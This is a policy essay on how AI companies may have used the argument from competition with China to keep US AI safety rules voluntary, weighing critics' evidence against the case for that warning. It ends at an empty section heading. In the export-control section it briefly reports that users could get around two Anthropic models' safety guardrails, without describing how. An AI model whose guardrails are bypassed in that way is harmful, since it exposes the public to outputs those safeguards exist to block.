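# Industry influence on US AI safety policy and the argument from competition with China

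## How federal AI policy is made and what counts as influence

The United States has no general federal statute on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Federal policy consists mostly of presidential orders, export restrictions, purchasing terms and promises from AI companies. These companies, their investors and their chip suppliers advise the government on how dangerous AI is, how to regulate it, and what China would gain if rules slowed American developers. Some critics believe this advice, especially the warning about China, keeps safety rules voluntary. Others think the advice is sound, or that officials would have made the same choices without it.

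The dispute is hard to settle because companies, officials and voters can hold the same view for different reasons, which outsiders cannot easily distinguish. Suppose a developer asks for voluntary testing and the White House then sets it up. The developer may have persuaded the president. The president may already have wanted it because he dislikes regulation. Or public worry may have led both to accept testing when they would have preferred to do nothing.

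### What influence means

*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) describes influence as an actor's ability to shape a decision in line with its own preferences. The test is therefore whether the decision would have been different if the company had kept quiet.

Nobody can observe influence directly, so researchers use indirect methods. Process tracing follows a decision step by step, from a group's request through its meetings to the official response. Dür thinks this method tends to underestimate influence, because lobbying behind closed doors leaves gaps in the evidence that a researcher can mistake for a lack of influence. Surveys of insiders measure a group's reputation for influence, which can depend on who is asked. In European trade policy, for example, campaign groups complained that business had all the power, while business lobbyists complained about the campaign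 groups.

Another method, preference attainment, compares what a group wanted with what it got. One version that Dür reviews scores influence like this:

influence = |G − S| − |G − F|

Here G is the group's ideal outcome, S is the official starting position and F is the final one. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that a draft presidential order of May 2026 would have let developers give the government access to certain models for up to 90 days before wider release, and that the version President Trump signed in June cut this to 30. A company that wanted zero days would score 90 − 30 = 60. But that score would overstate the company's influence if part of the change had another cause, such as the president changing his mind. And if officials had written 30 days into the first draft because they expected complaints, the score would be zero despite that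 influence.

Dür advises combining methods, because preference attainment tends to overestimate influence and process tracing to underestimate it. But a group may get the policy it wants without asking for it. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) uses a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities to examine organizations that hardly lobby, which most lobbying research leaves out.

### The instruments of federal policy

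A binding rule here means a legal requirement on AI developers that the government can enforce with penalties or by blocking a release. A voluntary framework is a set of safety practices that companies may adopt or drop without legal penalty. Federal policy instruments differ in who can create them and how binding they are.

| Instrument | Who can create it | Does it bind AI companies? |
|---|---|---|
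| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote of both houses over a veto | Yes, and it can override state law on the same subject (preemption) |
| Agency rule | A federal agency, within powers that Congress has given it | Yes |
| Executive order | The president | It binds federal agencies, and reaches companies only through some other legal power |
| Export control | Chiefly the Commerce Department, for commercial technology | Yes, when they supply a good, a technology or access to it to foreign countries or foreign nationals |
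| Procurement terms | The agencies that buy AI, often on the president's instructions | Only companies that want the contract |
| Voluntary framework | The White House, an agency or the companies themselves | No |

Executive orders cause the most confusion. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* explains that an order has the force of law only if it rests on a power granted to the president. President Biden's order of October 2023 put testing and reporting requirements on AI developers, as the law firm Linklaters (2026) notes. Other orders apply only to the civil service. In September 2026, Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). A later president can revoke any order, as Trump did with Biden's, including those that companies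 like. The June 2026 order rules out reading its framework as authority for mandatory licensing of new models, but Linklaters warned clients that a president could repeal that protection very easily.

Export controls are much stronger. A 2018 statute gives the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security its main powers (Federal Register, 2020), and the bureau does not always have to consult the public before using them. It can also act against a single firm. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the department sent Anthropic a letter requiring export licenses for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found that users could get around the models' safety guardrails. That same month, the administration disclaimed mandatory licensing for releasing models.

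Procurement lets the government put financial pressure on developers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists among Trump's actions a July 2025 order against federal use of models with "ideological biases or social agendas". A developer can ignore such terms, but it loses the sale. Buying is harder to distinguish from regulating when a voluntary framework affects who wins contracts. Linklaters expected developers who joined the June framework to be better placed for government work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, whom Lennett quotes, wrote of a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'". Senator Bernie Sanders accepted that the framework was voluntary and complained that the order did almost nothing to protect Americans. Both can be right, because a company may face commercial pressure to join but no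 legal penalty for leaving.

The clearest voluntary framework is the accord of September 29, 2026, which Trump called "morally binding". Its signatories promised internal controls, independent outside auditors and board committees to read the auditors' reports. The text also says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Such promises may still carry some legal risk. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale told companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check them against what they tell Congress and regulators.

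Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes export controls, voluntary testing and procurement guidelines as the building blocks of the administration's approach, and notes that few published standards come with them. This makes influence harder to trace, because an ordinary agency rule usually leaves a public file of proposals, comments and replies, while a telephone call or a letter to one company usually does not. The record is therefore thinnest for the instruments the government uses most.

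### Who takes part

Frontier developers build frontier models, which are among the most capable in existence when released. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed the September accord. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, also signed it. Nvidia sells to the developers and has a direct stake in how far export controls restrict its sales to China. Venture capital firms own shares in younger AI companies and tend to judge rules by their cost to start-ups. Trade associations lobby for many firms at once, which lets a company back a position without putting its name to it.

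These groups want different things, and the developers also disagree with each other. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down that month and OpenAI's Sam Altman matched his commitment, while Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea but promised nothing similar. Anyone who claims that "industry" got its way therefore needs to name the company and what it asked for.

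The White House issues executive orders and negotiates accords. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that Vice President Vance praised the White House's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The Commerce Department controls exports and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models. Only Congress can pass statutes, and it can summon executives to testify whether or not it passes one.

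### Regulatory capture, and the claims inside it

Harmful industry influence is usually called regulatory capture. The idea owes most to *The theory of economic regulation*, a 1971 article by the Chicago economist George Stigler. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase there. Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", which has it designed and run mainly for its own benefit. He thought an industry typically wants the state to protect it from rivals. One of his examples is the railroads' campaign against trucks in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana capped a truck's load at 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

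Stigler inferred the purpose of a regulation from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that nearly every policy benefits somebody, so a search for winners will always succeed. A strict testing rule might help a large AI developer by burdening its smaller rivals, and still be good for the public. In their definition, capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly moves regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone who alleges it should therefore do the following:

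- set out an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could defeat
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's
- show that the industry meant to cause the shift, and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it

This is a demanding standard, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it will miss some real cases. Their best illustration of the need for it is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president to keep the new Interstate Commerce Commission because it would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars quoted the letter for decades as proof of capture, but it shows only that one man with a stake in the outcome expected capture. A leaked memo from an AI lobbyist would deserve the same caution.

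The definition of capture is hard to apply to AI for two reasons. First, Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that the public interest can be inferred from the statutes Congress has passed, but Congress has passed none on frontier AI safety, so anyone who alleges capture has to propose and defend their own standard. Second, Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation, and strong if the public would be better off scrapping or entirely replacing the existing regulation. Both categories assume that a regulation exists, but critics of the AI industry mostly complain that a rule was never adopted.

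*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) takes a looser definition of capture from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers any process through which special interests affect state intervention. Under that definition, even good advice from a special interest counts as capture if an official follows it. The accusation better fits the narrower sense, in which policy serves the industry at the public's expense because of the industry's influence.

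That accusation contains several claims, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the rest. Companies plainly have access to officials; their leaders signed the September accord at the White House. It is harder to establish whether they change decisions. By Lennett's account, Trump called off the signing of the May draft after an overnight pressure campaign by Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks. The timing suggests the campaign influenced him, but Trump gave objections of his own, and both may have mattered. Whether the change hurt the public is a separate question. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the June text nearly identical to the leaked draft, so the answer depends largely on what 60 more days of government access would have been worth.

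### The race framing and the China argument

Discussions of China conflate two ideas, the race framing and the China argument. The race framing describes AI as a contest between the United States and China that one of them will win. The China argument adds that a binding rule on American AI developers would help China overtake the United States, so the government should not adopt one. Trump made a brief version of this argument when he explained why he had not signed the May draft. He said "We're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he did not want to get in the way of that (Fortune, 2026).

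The framing of AI as a race with China becomes an argument against a safety rule only with three further premises: the rule slows American developers enough to matter, China is in a position to use the delay, and the loss outweighs whatever safety the rule provides. A person can believe firmly in the race and reject any of these. Export controls, for example, are binding rules that officials defend by pointing to China. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* describes controls meant to counter China's program for turning commercial technology to military use. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wants his party to offer safeguards that still let America move fast, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Counting speeches about beating China therefore doesn't measure support for the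 China argument, because a politician can give one without taking a position on safety rules.

### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

The 2023 dates come from Groll and Vasquez's *White House executive order on AI seeks to address security risks* (2023). The March and early May 2026 entries come from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), and the last deadline comes from Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

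- July 21, 2023: President Biden meets AI executives at the White House.
- October 30, 2023: Biden issues an executive order with testing and reporting requirements for AI developers.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's order.
- July 1, 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.
- July 2025: Trump releases an AI Action Plan that calls for removing burdensome regulations, the White House records.
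- December 2025: Trump signs an executive order directed against differing state AI laws.
- March 2026: The White House proposes a national legislative framework for AI.
- May 2026: The Department of War announces agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks.
- May 21, 2026: Trump declines to sign a draft order on frontier models.
- June 2, 2026: Trump signs the revised order, with a voluntary framework for early government access.
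- June 2026: The Commerce Department requires export licenses for two Anthropic models.
- September 2026: Anthropic and OpenAI pledge to slow development.
- September 2026: Republican senators block attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, Lau and colleagues report.
- September 29, 2026: Trump and the leaders of six companies sign the voluntary accord.
- October 4, 2026: Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal AI policy, Xinhua reports.
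- November 2026: Democrats win the midterm elections and will control Congress from January.
- December 3, 2026: The task force and the companies set deadlines under the accord, including the end of the month for hiring outside safety auditors.
- December 4, 2026: Three serious frontier AI bills are on the table in Congress, by the count of Hashim and colleagues, and none is law.

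## The case that companies use the China argument to keep AI rules voluntary

Critics believe that companies use the China argument to weaken binding AI rules into voluntary ones or block them altogether. They argue that when an executive warns that Chinese developers are close behind, regulation looks unpatriotic, and officials who might have required safety testing only ask companies to do it voluntarily. Many companies could have found this argument useful independently, so the critics don't allege a conspiracy.

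Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge, has developed this view furthest. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that the story of a US-China race for dominance began as "a fiction" and in important ways still is one. He reasons that two countries are racing only if both are trying to win, and that almost nobody outside the West promotes the stronger versions of the story. In his view, the race that exists is mostly between American companies competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks.

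In 2026 he wrote a second paper, *When the chips are down*, with Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Liu, a journalist, drew on it for Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which describes how companies used the story of a race to seek military contracts, export controls and lighter regulation.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, made a similar charge before ChatGPT existed. Its *China in Global Tech Discourse* (2021) described the "arms race" framing as a defense against calls for restraint and regulation. Its *AI Arms Race 2.0* (2025) added that the framing also wins companies investment and subsidies, because officials come to see the companies as national assets. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law scholar Gilad Abiri goes beyond the companies' motives and argues that a country that drops its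 safety rules to win the race makes itself less safe.

### How the talking point developed

According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The New Yorker, which Liu cites, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI asked US intelligence officials in 2017 for billions of dollars in public money, so that his company could keep up with what he described as a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One of the officials came to see this as a sales pitch. Altman was using the race with China to ask for money, not for lighter regulation.

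When senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about the Cambridge Analytica data scandal in April 2018, he told them that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones, according to Liu. The AI Now Institute (2023) identifies the restriction at issue as a requirement to get users' consent. An Associated Press photographer also captured Zuckerberg's notes for the hearing, which included the reply "break up strengthens Chinese companies" in case a senator proposed breaking up Facebook. The notes are unusually good evidence of intent because they show that he had prepared the point as an answer to an antitrust question, though they don't show whether he believed it.

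Over the next four years, companies and their lobbyists used the argument against several antitrust and privacy bills, which the AI Now Institute lists:

- In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg of Facebook said that people worried about the size of American technology companies should remember that nobody was going to break up the Chinese ones.
- In 2021 a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google published a paper on the national security risks of House antitrust bills. One objection was that limits on mergers would bind American companies but not their foreign rivals.
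- Twelve former security officials then made a similar case in a letter. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations with links to large technology companies or funding from them.
- In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce warned that a federal privacy bill could make American companies less competitive during a "global race with China" over AI.

None of these bills was about AI safety, but the critics see the later AI campaigns as using the same warning to lobby against different bills.

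The argument entered debates over AI safety after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In a 2023 essay, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen opposed safety regulation and called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI. Abiri notes that a leading technology trade group told a Senate hearing that year that excessive regulation would give "authoritarian nations" an advantage.

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Transformer reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

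This campaign is the clearest early use of the China argument against a binding safety rule, but it is weak evidence that the argument works. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* (2024) acknowledges that opponents also relied heavily on economic arguments about innovation, even though its author sides with the critics. The industry was also divided. Elon Musk endorsed the bill, and Anthropic, which had asked for amendments, told the governor that the benefits of the final version probably outweighed its costs.

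The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang of the AI data company Scale AI ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post. Its headline, "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War," did not mention safety rules. The advertisement linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Scale had won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022, so it stood to gain from military spending as well as from any lighter regulation.

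### OpenAI's 2025 submission

The most detailed example is a document that OpenAI sent to the White House on March 13, 2025, after officials asked for suggestions for Trump's AI Action Plan. OpenAI (2025) made five groups of requests and connected each to China.

| What OpenAI asked for | How it brought in China |
|---|---|
| A "purely voluntary" federal framework, with protection from state rules on frontier model security such as SB 1047 | State laws burden American developers and are harder to enforce against companies based in China |
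| Export policy that spreads American AI abroad while restricting sales to China | China will pressure countries that need AI tools and infrastructure money into using its systems |
| Freedom to train models on copyrighted material | Chinese developers will use the material anyway |
| Public support for data centers and power | Investment will otherwise go to projects that the Chinese Communist Party backs |
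| Faster adoption of AI by federal agencies | China is moving toward ambitious targets for government use |

Transformer reports that the document mentions China more than 30 times, which is correct only if the count includes abbreviations. The word "China" appears three times and "Chinese" twice, while "PRC" (People's Republic of China) appears 19 times and "CCP" (Chinese Communist Party) 12 times.

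OpenAI's request about state laws contains the full China argument: a rule that binds American developers but not Chinese ones gives the Chinese ones a relative advantage, so Washington should replace it with a voluntary arrangement. OpenAI used its most dramatic language for copyright. It wrote that if Chinese developers had unfettered access to data and American companies had no fair use access, "the race for AI is effectively over" and "America loses". Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China (2025), quote the second phrase as though it also applied to energy infrastructure and state regulation, but OpenAI used it only about copyright.

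The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI #11* that an unkind reader would call much of OpenAI's submission "corporate jingoistic propaganda". OpenAI may have chosen that tone partly to suit the White House. The submission opens with a quotation from Trump's order of January 2025, which had already made American "global dominance" in AI official policy. The submission therefore illustrates how a company ties its requests to the race with China, but it is poor evidence that OpenAI persuaded the White House to treat AI as a race.

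Other companies used similar language. Abiri reports that Google, in its own submission, described a "global AI competition" and asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. Zuckerberg still used the race framing in an August 2026 essay about the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the essay as a sign of how far this framing has spread.

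### From a pattern of statements to a charge of influence

The critics' reasoning from this record runs roughly as follows:

1. The people who warn about China gain from the policies they recommend.
2. They attach the warning to requests that have little to do with each other.
3. They use it when a binding rule is close.
4. People who use it, and people who watch them, report that it changes officials' minds.
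5. The warning is therefore a lobbying tool, and federal rules would be stricter without it.

The financial gains from the China argument are well documented. Transformer reports that Palantir, whose chief executive says that either America or its adversaries will "own AI", won military contracts worth up to $10 billion. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a widely read essay in 2024 that called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China. He then started a hedge fund that invests in energy companies, chips and data centers and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. But both men profit mainly from public contracts and construction, and neither depends on safety rules staying voluntary. Some companies also lose from the race framing. Nvidia sells fewer chips when officials respond to China with export controls, which is why the AI Now Institute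 calls the framing a "double-edged sword" for such firms.

In its own text, OpenAI attached the warning about China to many requests. Whether those requests are unrelated is a matter of judgment, since electricity, training data and regulation could all plausibly affect how fast a country develops AI. The argument always led to something OpenAI wanted, which is more suspicious. OpenAI never concluded that competition with China called for a binding safety rule at home, although one could argue that a serious accident at an American developer would set the country back.

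The claim that executives talk about China more when a rule is near has less support. The AI Now Institute lists three pending measures that the argument was used against: a federal data protection law, the antitrust bills of 2022 and a broad AI accountability bill. These examples can't establish the pattern without a comparison with quieter periods, and Altman's 2017 pitch and Wang's advertisement show that executives raise China then too. Companies also make their other arguments against a bill while it is pending, because that is when they can influence it.

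The evidence that the warning works is mostly testimony. Responsible Statecraft reports Andreessen saying that policymakers he meets in Washington start out in favor of regulating AI but switch to wanting American companies to succeed when he brings up China. Hashim told the same outlet that experienced lobbyists talk about China "because it works". Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Liu that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

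These remarks establish only a reputation for influence. Andreessen is reporting his own persuasiveness. Hashim infers the effect from lobbyists' continued use of the argument, which shows only that they expect it to work. He also edits Transformer and co-wrote the 2026 paper, so his remark, the paper and Liu's article are not independent sources.

The China argument has also clearly failed at least once. In July 2021 President Biden signed an order on competition which stated that the answer to powerful foreign monopolies was not "the tolerance of domestic monopolization". The AI Now Institute itself cites this as a sign that the government had not completely accepted the argument.

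The conclusion that companies' use of the China argument has kept AI rules voluntary is an inference. Responsible Statecraft asserts that race rhetoric has almost completely blocked meaningful federal legislation. It cites Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, who said Republicans would not support such regulation because they wanted to preserve American technological dominance. His statement is direct evidence that a powerful legislator accepted the argument, but it doesn't show that he got it from a company or that he would have supported regulation without it.

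### Self-interest and sincerity

The China argument can be correct even if the companies making it profit from it. If it is, officials who follow it are acting on good advice, whoever gave it to them.

A company's self-interest makes its warning about China weaker evidence. If the company would give the warning whether or not Chinese developers were about to overtake it, the warning should barely change an official's mind, and the official needs a source with less at stake. The critics' evidence about companies' motives supports this conclusion, but it can't show that China is harmless or that a particular safety rule would impose little burden.

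Many people who make the China argument are probably sincere. Liu accepts in Transformer that some are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Abiri thinks corporate interests alone can't explain why policymakers who want security accept the argument, and suggests that people tend to see contests as more zero-sum than they are. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of the academic and policy literature, concludes that the Cold War framing grew largely because state actors and policy experts treated AI as a matter of national security, although critics say it also promotes commercial interests. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, one speaker denied that competition with China drives most US policy, but agreed that some people on both sides see a race.

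This makes it more plausible that companies amplified officials' existing fear of China and directed it toward the policies they wanted. They are unlikely to have created that fear. Amplification is also harder to test for, because an official who was already worried about China would say much the same things with or without the lobbying.

Some of the critics also have interests to declare. Liu discloses that Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, is Transformer's main funder and also funds the center where she is a resident journalist. The foundation is a party to this debate. By her account, it funded two of the research groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on China, once gave OpenAI $30 million, and has close links with Anthropic. Abiri teaches at Peking University, as the first page of his article states. A skeptic could use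 these facts to discount what Liu and Abiri write, as they discount what Altman and Wang say, but the arguments on both sides still need an answer.

### Abiri's argument that both countries lose

Companies' motives don't determine whether the China argument is right, so critics also dispute the argument itself. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that China does not appear to be racing toward AGI. Abiri accepts that there is a contest but asks whether dropping safety rules would help a country win anything valuable.

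Abiri calls the policy he opposes the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters hold that each month gained is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight, so a government should win first and regulate later. Like the China argument in general, this view holds only if safety rules slow developers enough to matter and the security gained outweighs the safety given up. Abiri points out that it also requires a burst of speed to put a country so far ahead that rivals cannot quickly catch up.

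He rejects all three assumptions. As evidence against a lasting lead, he cites a ranking based on users' preferences between models' answers. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one in that ranking fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. He attributes the decline to falling costs, published research, leaks and researchers moving between employers and countries.

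From there he describes a cycle in which American officials see Chinese progress and loosen their rules to stay ahead. Chinese officials then see American developers working with fewer restrictions and loosen their own rules. Each government can cite the other's decision as proof that it had no choice. Because capabilities spread within months, neither country keeps the lead it loosened its rules to get. Both end up with powerful systems that are less tested, that criminals and hostile states can copy, and that their developers may be unable to control. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself alarm its rivals, who respond in ways that leave everyone less safe.

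Abiri quotes officials to support the American half of the cycle. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a 2025 hearing on the AI race, said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Abiri admits that his evidence for the Chinese half is more circumstantial, because the Chinese government makes policy out of public view. He quotes President Xi Jinping's 2018 instruction to take the "high ground" in core AI technologies. His main example of deregulation is China's final rules on generative AI, issued in July 2023, which dropped a blanket licensing requirement that had been in the draft.

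That example doesn't fit the cycle well. In July 2023 the United States had not loosened any AI safety rules. Biden added testing and reporting requirements three months later, and Trump revoked them only in January 2025. Beijing therefore can't have been reacting to American deregulation, though it may have been reacting to American technical progress. China also kept binding requirements for security assessments and algorithm filings. Abiri's evidence supports the modest claim that both governments let competition influence their rules, but it doesn't yet show that each country's deregulation causes the other's.

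### Whether talk of a race can start one

Some also worry that Americans could bring about the race by talking about it. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) examined the dangers of race rhetoric as well as those of an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and a higher risk of conflict. Liu warns that the story could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. If Chinese leaders keep hearing that the United States intends to dominate AI, they may decide that they have to race. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and advise the United States to avoid provoking it.

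The most direct evidence is an anecdote from Sacks, who was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan. The plan begins by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance. Sacks told Liu that a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. One remark can't establish an effect on Chinese policy, but it suggests that American talk of a race with China could weaken the position of Chinese officials and researchers who want rules.

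Ó hÉigeartaigh's two main claims are also in tension. He argues that American race talk could push China into a race, and that after years of such talk China is still not racing toward AGI. If the second claim is right, the talk has not been enough to push China into a race so far. He could reply that the strongest versions of this talk date only from the release of ChatGPT, and that Chinese policy may take longer than that to respond.

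## The case that the warning about China is sound advice

The warning about China could be sound even if Chinese leaders have no plan to build AGI, as long as Chinese developers are close behind and ready to use any delay that American rules cause. People who make this case include David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until March 2026; Marc Andreessen; and Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee. Several company leaders also oppose prior approval, a requirement that the government clear a model before its release.

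Put together from their statements, the argument runs:

1. The country that leads in AI gains lasting economic and military power.
2. The United States leads, but only by months.
3. Waiting for approval and complying with conflicting state laws would use up some of those months.
4. China would not hold back its own developers in return.
5. Anyone who proposes a binding rule therefore has to show that it is worth the lost time.

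### What the leader would gain

Cruz said in May 2025 that the winner of the AI race "will dominate the coming decades, both economically and militarily", according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. Andreessen also fears for political freedom. He wrote in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that the Chinese Communist Party means to spread its AI wherever it already powers 5G networks, lends money or supplies apps such as TikTok. In Wladawsky-Berger's (2023) summary, the danger is that China would export AI to the rest of the world as a tool of authoritarian population control.

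*AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (Rosen, 2026) reports that Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told Congress in April 2026 that Iran had recently attacked American forces with weapons that used Chinese AI. If he is right, Chinese AI is already dangerous in the hands of American adversaries, but the American lead in AI did not prevent the attack.

These examples don't explain why an advantage would last if Chinese developers are only months behind, which was one of Abiri's objections. Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) of a Senate Commerce Committee hearing that May records Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, saying that technology markets are shaped by network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people adopt it. He thought Huawei's success in 5G showed that the first supplier into a country is hard to displace. Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker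 AMD, described a similar cycle in which more users attract more developers, who improve the technology and extend the lead. A lead of a few months could therefore matter a great deal if other countries choose their suppliers in that time.

This is the best support for the claim about lasting power, but release dates are only one influence on which country's AI others adopt. Smith also mentioned export rules, financing and trust. Some safety rules might even encourage adoption. Smith told senators that most sizable American companies now follow European privacy law at home, because Europe passed such a law and the United States did not. He wanted Congress to adopt a light set of AI standards that other countries could copy.

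### How short the lead is, and whether China would wait

In June 2025 Sacks said China was perhaps three to six months behind the US in AI, according to *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says* (Alper, 2025). The White House later explained that he meant AI models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*. A year later he estimated the US lead at six to nine months and warned that the country could lose it through overregulation, according to *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026). Mahmood estimated the lead at about seven months.

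By Sacks's own estimates, the lead grew by three months in a year when he repeatedly warned that it was in danger. The estimates are probably too rough to show a change of that size, which is a problem for the argument because the government review he opposed in 2026 was also three months long.

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models in blind tests of front-end coding. Sacks responded on X that "this is how you lose the AI race". Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that he blamed bans on new data centers and the push for federal agencies to approve models before release. But no federal law required such approval, so it can't explain Moonshot's progress. Kimi K3 is evidence that the US lead is short, but not that safety rules are shortening it.

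Sacks also wrote that other countries "won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves down". American regulators have no direct way to stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. Supporters of regulation have raised the same problem. In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing, Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat, points out that a new US agency would have no power over AI that comes from abroad.

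It is less certain that China would refuse to match American restraint. Before Trump's 2026 trip to China, Sacks himself thought the two countries could find common ground on AI, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*. Sam Altman told the 2023 hearing that American influence over the chip supply chain could help Washington set international standards. If they are right, the United States could offer to restrain its developers if China did the same, and a rule that looks disadvantageous on its own might be worth having as part of a deal.

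### The burden of proof and the rules it covers

Cruz and Sacks put the burden of proof on regulators because of what happened with the internet. Cruz told the 2025 hearing that Congress regulated the early internet lightly while Europe regulated it heavily. He said the two economies were about the same size in 1993 and the American one is now more than 50% larger. He attributed nearly all of the difference to technology and shale energy. Internet rules did not affect shale production, so even on his account they explain only part of the gap.

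Others draw the opposite lesson from the same history. Durbin said in 2023 that the government had stayed out of the way of online platforms and that he was not sure he liked the result. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, who testified beside Altman, wanted developers to make a safety case before wide release, as drug companies do. Both lessons could be correct, since light regulation may produce both dominant companies and serious harm. Who should bear the burden of proof then depends on whether regulating too much or too little seems worse, and competition with China is only one consideration.

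The China argument is strongest against licensing, because a developer without a license has to wait and may never get permission. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that the government have standing power to block models that fail independent safety tests, and Axios reads Sacks's post about Kimi K3 as a possible reply. Pre-release review would slow developers less if the government couldn't block a release, because the wait would have a fixed end. Liability, which lets people harmed by a model sue its developer, involves no waiting period, but it could still slow American companies if fear of lawsuits leads them to test for longer or cancel products, and a Chinese company that gives its model away may be harder to sue.

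Conflicting state laws are a different kind of burden. Altman told the 2025 hearing that it was hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of rules. Michael Intrator of the data center company CoreWeave worried about building in a state whose rules later kept him from making full use of the investment. Neither estimated how many months of delay this would cause, and some of the burden would be money and lawyers' time. Their complaint is also an argument for a federal law. Sacks said in March 2026 that Congress could pass a single national framework with Democratic votes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tech Adviser Sees Path to AI Bill That Even Democrats Like* (2026).

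The argument from competition with China hardly applies to incident reporting, which would require a developer to tell the government when a model causes or nearly causes serious harm. Developers would report after the event, so the requirement would not delay releases. An opponent could object that reports might leak or take up staff time, but would struggle to show that reporting puts China ahead. Someone who accepts every step of the China argument can therefore still support some binding rules.

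### A 90-day review and a lead of six to nine months

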